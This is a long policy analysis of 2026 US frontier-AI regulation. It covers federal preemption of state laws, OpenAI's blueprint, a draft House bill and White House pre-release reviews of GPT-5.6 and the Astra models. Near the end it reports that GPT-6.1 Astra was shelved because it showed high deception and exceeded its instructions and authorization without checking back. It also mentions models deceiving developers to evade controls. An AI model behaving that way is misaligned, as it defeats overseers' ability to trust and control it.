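Who counts as a qualified auditor is still undecided. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had asked in November who would audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would profit from a strict answer, but Khan and ARI raise the same question about the blueprint. The deadlines also apply only to hiring an auditor and, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet every deadline by the end of January before its auditor had completed any work.

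## Deciding when federal law replaces state law

The accord is not legally binding, so most of the safety duties that courts can enforce against American frontier developers still come from state law. OpenAI and the White House both want Congress to override those laws eventually, but they disagree about what should replace them and whether the replacement must be in place first.

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, so Congress can override a state law by passing its own. Courts can also strike down state laws. A president cannot cancel one, so the White House has tried to act through both Congress and the courts.

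### The White House's lawsuits and legislative plan

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal rules override it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

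Trump also gave four other jobs to federal agencies:

- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with a law on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allows.
- Agencies that award discretionary grants consider refusing them to a state unless it agrees not to enforce such a law while it receives the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules.
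- The Federal Trade Commission explains when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

Commerce's list must include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's SB 53 is a plausible target because it works mainly through disclosure. A judge would still have to agree that the disclosures it requires are unconstitutional. The administration has also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

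Lawsuits and grant conditions work one state at a time, and Trump accepts in his order that a national standard needs Congress. In its March framework, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development at all, because the White House argues that it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their child protection laws, their zoning powers over data centres, and control over their own use of AI.

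The framework recommends much less for Congress to enact in return. It calls for some new duties, such as age checks on AI services that children are likely to use. On frontier models, it asks only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand them and make plans for any concerns, partly by consulting developers. It contains no duty to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or report an incident. It also advises Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". If Congress followed these recommendations exactly, it would override the state frontier laws and put almost nothing binding in their place.

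The White House did not revisit these issues in its June order, which mentions state and local authorities only as possible recipients of cybersecurity tools. The March framework is therefore still the fullest statement of the administration's position, but it was released 18 days before Anthropic announced Mythos and may no longer reflect every official's views.

### OpenAI's sequence

Under reverse federalism, OpenAI wants Congress to first enact the substance of the three state frontier laws and then add a formal role for CAISI. Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" only once this "comprehensive federal framework" is in place.

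The two plans also differ on liability. Under the March framework, a state could not penalise a developer for a third party's crime, such as an attack planned with the developer's model. OpenAI rejects a blanket safe harbor, but its blueprint doesn't specify whether victims would sue under state or federal law.

OpenAI's earlier position was much closer to the White House's. In March 2025 it urged the federal government to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reports. More than 781 AI bills were pending in state legislatures at the time. OpenAI's proposal made federal testing voluntary, so developers would have gained relief from state laws without facing mandatory federal tests.

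In his July 15, 2026 post, OpenAI's Lehane wrote that states could create "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another while Congress was still deciding. He said every state's law should include a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that going further risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would divert developers' resources from safety.

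Lehane's list for the states is shorter than OpenAI's list for Congress, which also includes security for model weights and whistleblower protection. The blueprint calls the state laws a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint", but Lehane treats roughly the same content as the limit for state laws. OpenAI is in effect asking states to hold back now and Congress to preempt state laws later. A state legislator who thinks the existing laws are too weak gets little from this approach unless Congress acts.

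In September OpenAI backed four California bills, and Lehane admitted that the company had changed its mind about some bills there. Supporting state bills is consistent with reverse federalism as long as there is no federal law. It also makes OpenAI's current position easier to believe than its 2025 one, because a company that only wanted to get rid of state rules would have little reason to help pass more.

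### The draft House bill as a third design

The draft House bill would override state law on AI development, as the White House proposes, and impose duties close to those OpenAI proposes. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors, and CAISI would become an office established by law. In return, the bill would bar states from regulating model development for three years.

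The bill's testing programme for models is voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, while OpenAI proposes a compulsory test. But the bill's twice-yearly audits are stricter than the audits OpenAI proposes.

| | White House | Blueprint | Draft House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Rules on AI development, and AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | Laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model |
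| Frontier safety duties in return | None | Seven duties and a compulsory CAISI test | Frameworks, incident reports and audits twice a year |
| When state law gives way | No condition stated | Once the federal framework is "in place" | Apparently on enactment |
| End date | None | None | Three years after enactment |
| What states keep | General laws, child protection, zoning, their own use of AI | Youth protection, energy and environment, AI education | General laws, common-law claims, rules on use and deployment |

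Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, avoiding the word "preempted". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself makes no such distinction. "Federalize" is partly fair because much of the bill's text comes from California's SB 53, but California could no longer enforce its own version.

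### How much state law the bill would displace

Supporters and critics disagree about how many state laws the phrase "specifically regulating the development" would preempt. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) found no existing preemption law that uses the phrase, so judges would have no direct precedent for interpreting it. The bill defines development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for release.

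Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the court held that the sales ban regulated their operations indirectly. A chatbot law might fail in the same way if a company could comply only by retraining its model. A judge might then decide that the state was regulating development, even though the law addressed the company that runs the chatbot.

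On this reading, the bill would almost certainly displace Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's algorithmic bias law. It would also displace a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's own office lists California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as a law the bill would displace. None of these laws is mainly about catastrophic risk, and the bill would not replace them with anything comparable.

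OpenAI's wording would probably leave all three in place, because they don't address frontier safety risks. But it would override some laws that the House bill would not. For example, a state might require developers to monitor their released models for users seeking help with biological weapons. The House bill would probably leave that law in place because it governs what happens after deployment. OpenAI's wording would override the law because it concerns a frontier risk, perhaps even if no federal rule required the same monitoring.

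The blueprint's phrase "the same frontier safety risks" leaves open how broadly federal law would replace state law. Congress could preempt by risk, which would bar states from passing any law on AI and biological weapons, for example. Or it could preempt by duty, so that a federal audit rule would displace only state audit rules. Bullock calls the second approach one-to-one preemption and considers it a very reasonable compromise. He thinks a majority of the AI safety community would support the House bill, or at least stay neutral, if its preemption clause clearly worked that way.

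### The gap between the old rules and the new ones

A federal law can displace state duties on the day the president signs it, but the federal office taking over may need months or years to get ready. If the handover happens too early, developers are under neither state nor federal oversight. The House bill has a mild form of this problem.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would give CAISI 180 days to set up a confidential channel for incident reports. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first licensed auditor. The sponsors' summary mentions no delay for preemption.

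SB 53 currently gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The House bill sets the same deadline but requires the developer to report through CAISI's new channel. Suppose that 60 days after the bill becomes law, a developer discovers that thieves copied its model's weights and used the model in a cyberattack that injured hospital patients. The attack is over, so the bill's separate duty to tell law enforcement about imminent danger within 24 hours does not apply.

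| Day | Preemption starts on enactment | Preemption starts when the federal channel opens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | California can no longer enforce SB 53's reporting duty. | SB 53's duty continues. |
| 60 | The developer discovers the theft and the injuries. | The developer discovers the theft and the injuries. |
| 75 | SB 53's deadline would have fallen today. CAISI has no channel yet, so the developer files nothing. | The developer must have reported to California by today. |
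| 180 | CAISI opens its channel, just within its deadline. | CAISI opens its channel, and the federal duty replaces California's. |
| 200 | The developer discovers a second incident and has until day 215 to tell CAISI. | The developer discovers a second incident and has until day 215 to tell CAISI. |

In the first version, a developer could keep the theft quiet for at least four months. Once the reporting channel opened, the developer could argue that its 15-day deadline had passed before there was anywhere to send a report. A reporting duty exists for developers that wouldn't tell the authorities voluntarily, though many would after an attack on a hospital.

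The second version closes the gap but needs a rule for the changeover. If the developer discovers an incident on day 170, the 15-day reporting deadline falls on day 185, after the switch. Congress could settle this by requiring the report to follow the law in force on the day of discovery.

Delaying the switch to federal law would not fix differences in what the laws cover. After the switch, nobody would have to report a model that deceived its developer to evade controls, because the House bill leaves such cases out. To preserve that requirement, Congress would have to add these cases to the federal definition or let California keep that part of its law.

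The longer gap concerns audits. Developers can't hire a licensed auditor until CAISI has written licensing rules, taken public comments, examined the applicants and issued licences, which it would have a year to do. The audit sections expire after three years, so even if CAISI finished on schedule, developers would have no federal audit for a third of that time. Audits at months 12, 18, 24 and 30 would make four rounds before the sections expire, or two if CAISI took a year longer than planned.

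OpenAI's blueprint could produce a larger gap or none, depending on what "in place" means. If it means enacted, preemption could begin years before CAISI is ready to run compulsory tests, because OpenAI sets no date for them. The immediate loss would be small, since none of the three state frontier laws includes a government test, but states could not add one while they waited for CAISI. If "in place" means operating, states could keep legislating until the federal tests began.

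Congress should choose the second meaning and apply it to each duty separately. Incident reporting could move to the federal government within months, and audits could move once enough auditors hold licences. An official could easily certify CAISI as "ready" too early, especially in an administration that wants to get rid of the state laws. Conditions that a court can check are safer, such as that the reporting channel accepts reports or that at least three auditors hold licences.

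The delay would mean developers have to follow the state rules for longer. That burden is small for incident reports, since a company that meets the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois normally meets California's deadline too.

If state law stayed in force until CAISI could do its job, and returned if CAISI later stopped doing it, developers would also have a reason to lobby for CAISI's funding. OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines instead gives them some freedom when CAISI is weak.

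### Weak enforcement and a Congress that never acts again

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's trade could be the minimum deal worth accepting, if the details are good. His main worry is enforcement after Congress agrees to it. With state enforcement gone, only the executive branch could enforce the federal law, and it might not do so, or might do so "selectively and capriciously". The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June makes that worry hard to dismiss.

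Mowshowitz also expects Congress to weaken the proposal. The state laws are already compromises, and Congress would water them down further, so OpenAI's opening proposal may be the strongest version. If Congress then preempted all state laws related to frontier risk and never legislated again, the country would have given up all future state safety laws in exchange for "modest transparency alone". States could still pass counterproductive AI laws, but not the most important ones. He would therefore limit preemption to state provisions that the federal law duplicates.

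Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also likes much of the blueprint but is extremely wary of accepting preemption. Reverse federalism has worked so far because states could act before Congress did. Preemption would stop states from doing so on frontier safety, so the next good idea would have to start in Congress, where AI safety bills have had far less success.

The House bill addresses part of the enforcement concern by letting state attorneys general sue for federal penalties. But they first have to opt in under regulations that the Commerce Secretary writes, so a slow secretary could keep them out of court. Congress could prevent this by writing the opt-in procedure into the law itself. If the US attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case has to wait. It resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits,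 so a lenient federal judgment could end a stricter state case.

The bill also addresses the fear that Congress will never return to the subject, because preemption ends after three years. In the statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined in releasing the draft, says it "ensures Congress remains engaged". If Congress did nothing, the federal duties would lapse and states could regulate development again. OpenAI's blueprint has no end date, so Mowshowitz's objection applies more strongly to it.

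Bullock is less concerned about the state laws the bill would cancel than about the new ones its three-year preemption would block from 2027 to 2029, when he expects more capable models and more political support for regulating them. He also fears that Congress would lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely, presumably by renewing the preemption without strengthening the rules.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that separate state laws would be worse. Houchin warns that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China. The December order says differing rules are hardest on startups. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports a single standard on economic and geopolitical grounds. Obernolte and Trahan also gave uniformity as one of the main reasons for their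 bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

This argument is serious for AI law in general but currently weak for frontier safety. The three state frontier laws largely agree with one another and apply only to the largest models, so a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model to answer customer emails has nothing to file under them. The conflicting state laws that would hurt it are those on chatbots, hiring software and privacy, and OpenAI's proposal would leave most of those in place. The argument would get stronger if many more states passed conflicting frontier laws, as Lehane fears they might.

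Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, although he opposes the House bill as written. Illinois requires audits but gives its officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so he expects companies to shop for lenient evaluators. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the House bill, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks, and CAISI could revoke a lenient auditor's licence. Building the expertise to do this takes years, so he wants the federal government to start now.

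His argument supports passing federal duties but doesn't justify cancelling the state ones. Both could apply at once, as federal and state rules do in many other fields. Preemption is largely a concession to get the bill through Congress. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws, and Trahan accepted that in exchange for safety rules Obernolte might otherwise not have supported. Whether the trade is fair depends on how closely the new duties match the state laws they displace, and on whether states keep their laws until the new duties work.

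### Opposition and prospects in Congress

Congress has resisted preempting state AI laws without safety rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The moratorium was one of at least two failed attempts at preemption before the December order, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

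Adding safety rules won the House bill sponsors from both parties but also gave each side something new to dislike. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads ARI, called the bill's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

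Industry had reservations about the bill. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supports the effort in general but told Roll Call that the bill has an "aggressive auditing regime" and could expose trade secrets. Lehane's July post called the draft "a productive step forward" without endorsing all of it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but also reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

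Party leaders are another obstacle. Bullock notes that neither sponsor appears to have their backing, and that House Democrats' AI commission said the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The White House has been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The bill would also let CAISI, now a non-regulatory office, write binding rules. The White House could easily see this as creating the new rulemaking body it told Congress not to create.

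In July the bill was still a discussion draft. Trahan's office had signalled that it might strengthen the whistleblower protections and give CAISI clearer powers to act on a bad audit, but neither change would narrow the preemption clause. In the Senate, Cruz blocked Warner's mandatory testing bill in September and was still working on his own. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The next Congress could reuse the text, but lawmakers would have to reintroduce it and find new votes for it. In the meantime, states can keep passing frontier laws, and the Justice Department's task force can keep challenging them in court.

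## Judging voluntary review by its first case, GPT-5.6

The White House was already reviewing models while Congress debated a testing law. In the first case, in late June 2026, officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government approved. The officials had no written procedure to follow, and the June order's deadline for the framework was still about five weeks away.

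### From the request to the public launch

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month, partly in Altman's meetings at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need officials' approval for each customer.

Altman told employees about the request on Wednesday, June 24. The Information reported that he called a limited release the best way to get the model to everyone soon. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

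The request came from two White House offices: the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Under the June order, their heads only advise on the framework. The stated reason was security. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman the same Wednesday and wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch; the June 12 directive against Anthropic applied to models that customers were already using.

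"Mythos-like" was a fair description in some respects. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. But when OpenAI tried Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the cyber level in its internal safety rules that calls for stronger safeguards. The company admitted that such thresholds miss some ways of misusing a model and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release, so some of the delay was its own choice.

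The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government", which sounds like a courtesy. Altman's remark to his staff is probably more accurate, since the softer wording suited both the company and the White House. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, security teams and foreign partners.

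CAISI did the additional testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that the government had given permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

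It's hard to tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer or only delayed its release. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI made "significant changes" at the government's request before the release, but doesn't describe them. CAISI could have explained the changes, but officials had told it in June to pause its public reports.

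### The unpublished framework

Altman returned to Washington in late July to brief officials and lawmakers on OpenAI's next models. The administration was then considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Bessent had helped develop one version, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was lobbying for a similar one. Both would have given companies more certainty than June's improvised reviews.

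On July 29, reporters asked Altman when or whether OpenAI would release its next model. "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about," he replied, according to PYMNTS. He thought the federal government should be able to test models with new levels of capability, but he did not commit to mandatory vetting. OpenAI's blueprint had asked for mandatory testing eight weeks earlier.

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was "complete by the deadline". Outsiders then expected to see at least the rules on access and confidentiality, because the June order classified only the cyber benchmark and the threshold. But an official told Axios that the unclassified status of these rules "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

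More than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participants would learn the details and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language article from the business news outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account of the meeting. It reports that the administration had not put any one department or official in charge, and that Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been complete.

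Government advisers also told the companies that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now. This is a large gap, because a check before release matters most for models developers cannot withdraw afterwards.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, in which case the permanent procedure would resemble the handling of GPT-5.6. Nobody outside the process could confirm this because the White House had still not released the text by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

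Secrecy is also a competitive problem. A small lab that missed the briefing had to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to join a review, while its largest rivals had commented on a draft. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

### The three Astra models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

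GPT-6 Astra was a harder case than GPT-5.6. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, OpenAI was sure that the model had these capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack that ran commands on the computer hosting the browser. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

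The federal review took place in the same period. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "productive process" on September 2. He had been less happy in June, but in September Lutnick was interviewing him on stage at a G20 event, where it would have been awkward to complain. OpenAI began a phased release the next day, starting with businesses so that they could fix their own weaknesses first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

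OpenAI left the federal review out of both *Path to Astra* and its release-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so customers could not learn from either what the American government had checked. The longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on outside tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The "new 'Astra' model" in the headline is GPT-6.1 Astra, not GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. A press statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirms this and supports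 the rest of the report. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said the new model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI presented this as its own safety decision, not as a response to a government request.

The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra somewhat supports the blueprint's position that developers can be trusted with the final say. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by making it, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A lab with nothing new to sell and a rival about to launch might have decided differently.

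Neither plan is well suited to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra. The June order's benchmark measures hacking ability, so it could miss deception altogether. Under the blueprint, CAISI would test for misalignment before a public release, but a developer that cancels the release would not have to have the model tested or publish findings. The company might still use the model internally, and only the blueprint's periodic assessments would cover that use.

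OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and one private review of it is public. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access on October 26, including to versions with safeguards removed. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio finished its final report four days before the launch and published a summary on December 2. A thorough test, a fix and a public account can therefore take less than six weeks in total, at least for one type of risk and when the developer cooperates.

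### GPT-5.6 compared with both designs

| | What happened to GPT-5.6 | June order | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two White House offices made a request. | The developer asks, and the NSA's director applies a secret threshold. | The model meets a threshold in law. |
| Tester | CAISI | The order names no office. | CAISI |
| Time limit | Officials announced none. The preview lasted 13 days. | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Congress sets a number of days. |
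| Early customers | The government approved about 20. | The developer and the government choose them together. | The blueprint has no such stage. |
| Published findings | CAISI published none. | The order requires none. | The developer publishes the findings and its response. |
| Power to stop the release | Officials claimed none, but OpenAI complied. | The order adds none. | CAISI has none. |

The June order's sequence would have been more cautious because it lets the government examine a model before the trusted partners receive it. With GPT-5.6, about 20 companies were already using the model while CAISI ran its additional tests. But officials ended up relying on CAISI, which supports Lehane's point that it was the office already able to do the work.

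Under a law based on the blueprint, OpenAI would have known in advance whether GPT-5.6 needed a test. CAISI would have had a deadline, and OpenAI could have launched to everyone once it passed. Outside experts could have used the published findings to judge whether "Mythos-like" was accurate and whether OpenAI's changes were worth the wait.

But none of this would have applied to GPT-5.6 in June 2026, even if Congress had passed the law on the day OpenAI proposed it. The blueprint would make testing mandatory only once CAISI has enough capacity, so testing would still have been voluntary.

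The law would not have prevented the request either, since the blueprint doesn't stop a White House office from asking a company to wait. It also leaves in place the export powers that Lutnick's department had just used against Anthropic. OpenAI had to answer less than two weeks after the department's directive forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and a company in that position would probably agree with or without a testing law. The law's main benefit would be a public date after which the developer was entitled to launch. Officials who wanted more time would have to explain why, and a company that refused could cite the statute.

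ARI's plan is stricter with the government. It would allow emergency orders to halt a release, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If officials had issued such an order on June 26, they would have had to go to court by June 29 or let OpenAI launch to everyone. This is a good safeguard against orders, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because the company agreed to a request and there was no order for a judge to review.

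### A licence or a precaution

Critics see the episode as licensing without the rules that a licensing law would contain. In their view, Ball's warning about de facto licensing came true within a month. ARI says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the system to Yicai as soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

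The customer list is the best evidence that the review of GPT-5.6 worked much like a permit, because deciding which companies may buy a model goes beyond asking to see it before launch. The White House's denial doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI could have had good reason to think it needed permission even though no law required it.

The White House's defenders can reply that officials had to do something before the rules were ready. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story published by WCCB Charlotte, noted that the framework was still incomplete and that the White House described its work with the labs as collaboration. The burden was also modest, since OpenAI had planned some staging anyway and Anthropic had voluntarily restricted Mythos in April. If GPT-5.6 had been as good at cyberattacks as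 officials feared, finding out would have been worth the two weeks.

That is a convincing reason for the June request, but a temporary one. If the customer approvals were a stopgap, they should have ended once the framework was ready, and the public should have been able to see what replaced them. OpenAI described the limits on GPT-6 Astra as part of its own safety plan, which suggests that the process had become less heavy-handed. But the White House kept the framework private after August, which is harder to defend than its earlier improvisation because outsiders can't check whether officials still had a say over customers.

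The GPT-5.6 case shows that a government can restrain a launch without a legal order. It is weak evidence about the June order's design, since officials acted before the NSA's threshold was due and through offices that the order treats as advisers. We also can't separate the effect of the request from that of Anthropic's punishment two weeks earlier. Without that punishment, a developer might have refused the same request.

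Most importantly, OpenAI agreed to the review, so nobody learned what would have happened if it had refused. The review is voluntary in practice if a developer can decline it and launch anyway without retaliation. OpenAI was unlikely to test this, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just watched a rival lose two products overnight.

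## How commentators read the split

Commentators had already been arguing for three weeks about how far OpenAI and the White House disagreed when the company agreed to hold back GPT-5.6. Most of the first assessments appeared within a day or two of the June order, and several misstated either the order or OpenAI's blueprint.

### A significant split or a slight one

Politico called the blueprint a "significant split" from the June order and counted at least two key differences: OpenAI wanted evaluations to be mandatory, and it wanted a civilian office to lead them. SiliconANGLE wrote on the same day that the blueprint "differs slightly" from the order. The two assessments differ in large part because SiliconANGLE covered the choice between CAISI and the NSA but left out that OpenAI wanted mandatory evaluations.

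"Slightly" is still defensible, because OpenAI and the White House both rejected an approval requirement and neither plan would have forced anyone to submit a model in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's mandate would not take effect until CAISI is ready. The White House also presented the order largely as a cybersecurity measure, meant to strengthen the country's defences, protect critical infrastructure and keep America ahead in AI. On that reading, the order and the blueprint serve different purposes, and Congress could add a testing law without undoing anything Trump had signed. This is the best defence of Altman's remark that policymakers could reconcile the two.

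Lehane called the order a "validation" of OpenAI's efforts, which is about half right. The White House had accepted that the government should see powerful models early, but it chose a voluntary review. OpenAI had proposed the same in March 2025, according to Axios, so the order validated that older position better than the one OpenAI published a day after the order.

Politico's reading is the most useful for a lawmaker. In that reading, the split makes a large difference only for developers that don't want the government to look at their models, because the others cooperate anyway.

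The comparison also changed within weeks, in a way that commentators who compared the two documents on June 3 could not have foreseen. On June 18, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy", in which the administration still opposed regulation in principle but intervened company by company, with few published standards. Compared with that practice, OpenAI was asking for more law and less official discretion.

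### Errors about the two texts

Section 3(c) of Trump's order limits only what officials can justify under section 3, so the order doesn't forbid mandatory testing, though the coverage can easily give the impression that it does. The Washington Times (2026) was more careful than most, writing that the order prohibits any interpretation that would make it a licensing or clearance requirement.

In the blueprint, OpenAI asks security agencies to lend CAISI staff and data, and expects CAISI to coordinate with them on what the findings mean. Headlines that set "civilian" against "NSA" encourage a second misreading, that OpenAI wants to keep the intelligence agencies out. OpenAI and the White House disagree about who should lead and whether the threshold should be secret.

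OpenAI's blueprint covers biological weapons, loss of control and other risks as well as cyber risks. The White House's review covers only cyber risks, and the third reading wrongly applies that limit to the blueprint.

Some smaller errors also matter:

- A Mashable article, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI and the White House have competing visions for regulating artificial intelligence* (2026), refers to two executive orders. There was one.
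- Semafor described a 30-day review before any public release. The order says "up to 30 days", covers only models above the cyber threshold, and counts back from the release to trusted partners.
- CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reported that federal agencies should not run models that have not "passed" a recognised evaluation. OpenAI wrote "undergone". Under its wording, an agency could use a model that did badly, as long as someone had evaluated it.
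- Khan, who is careful about the blueprint, describes the order as focused on "voluntary preclearance". The phrase is misleading because officials have no clearance to give.

### Congress, industry and the White House

Members of Congress reacted more to the June order and the legislative calendar than to the details of OpenAI's paper. When Semafor asked Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, whether Congress could pass something in 2026, Cantwell answered, "It's June." Cantwell added that before Trump's order, "we were willing to talk." If other Democrats agreed, the order had made the federal law OpenAI wanted harder to pass.

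Representative Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, said the order was not enough and that states would have to act until Congress did. His position resembles the first half of reverse federalism, though he didn't offer to give up the state laws once Congress acted. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Bessent asking what the Treasury had done to protect banks from AI-enabled attacks. Semafor counted Republican Senator Josh Hawley among the populists reluctant to give AI companies anything like a win.

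Trahan, a sponsor of the draft House bill, was the most hopeful. She worried that inaction would leave the rules to "a couple of powerful private companies", but on June 9 she still hoped for action that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

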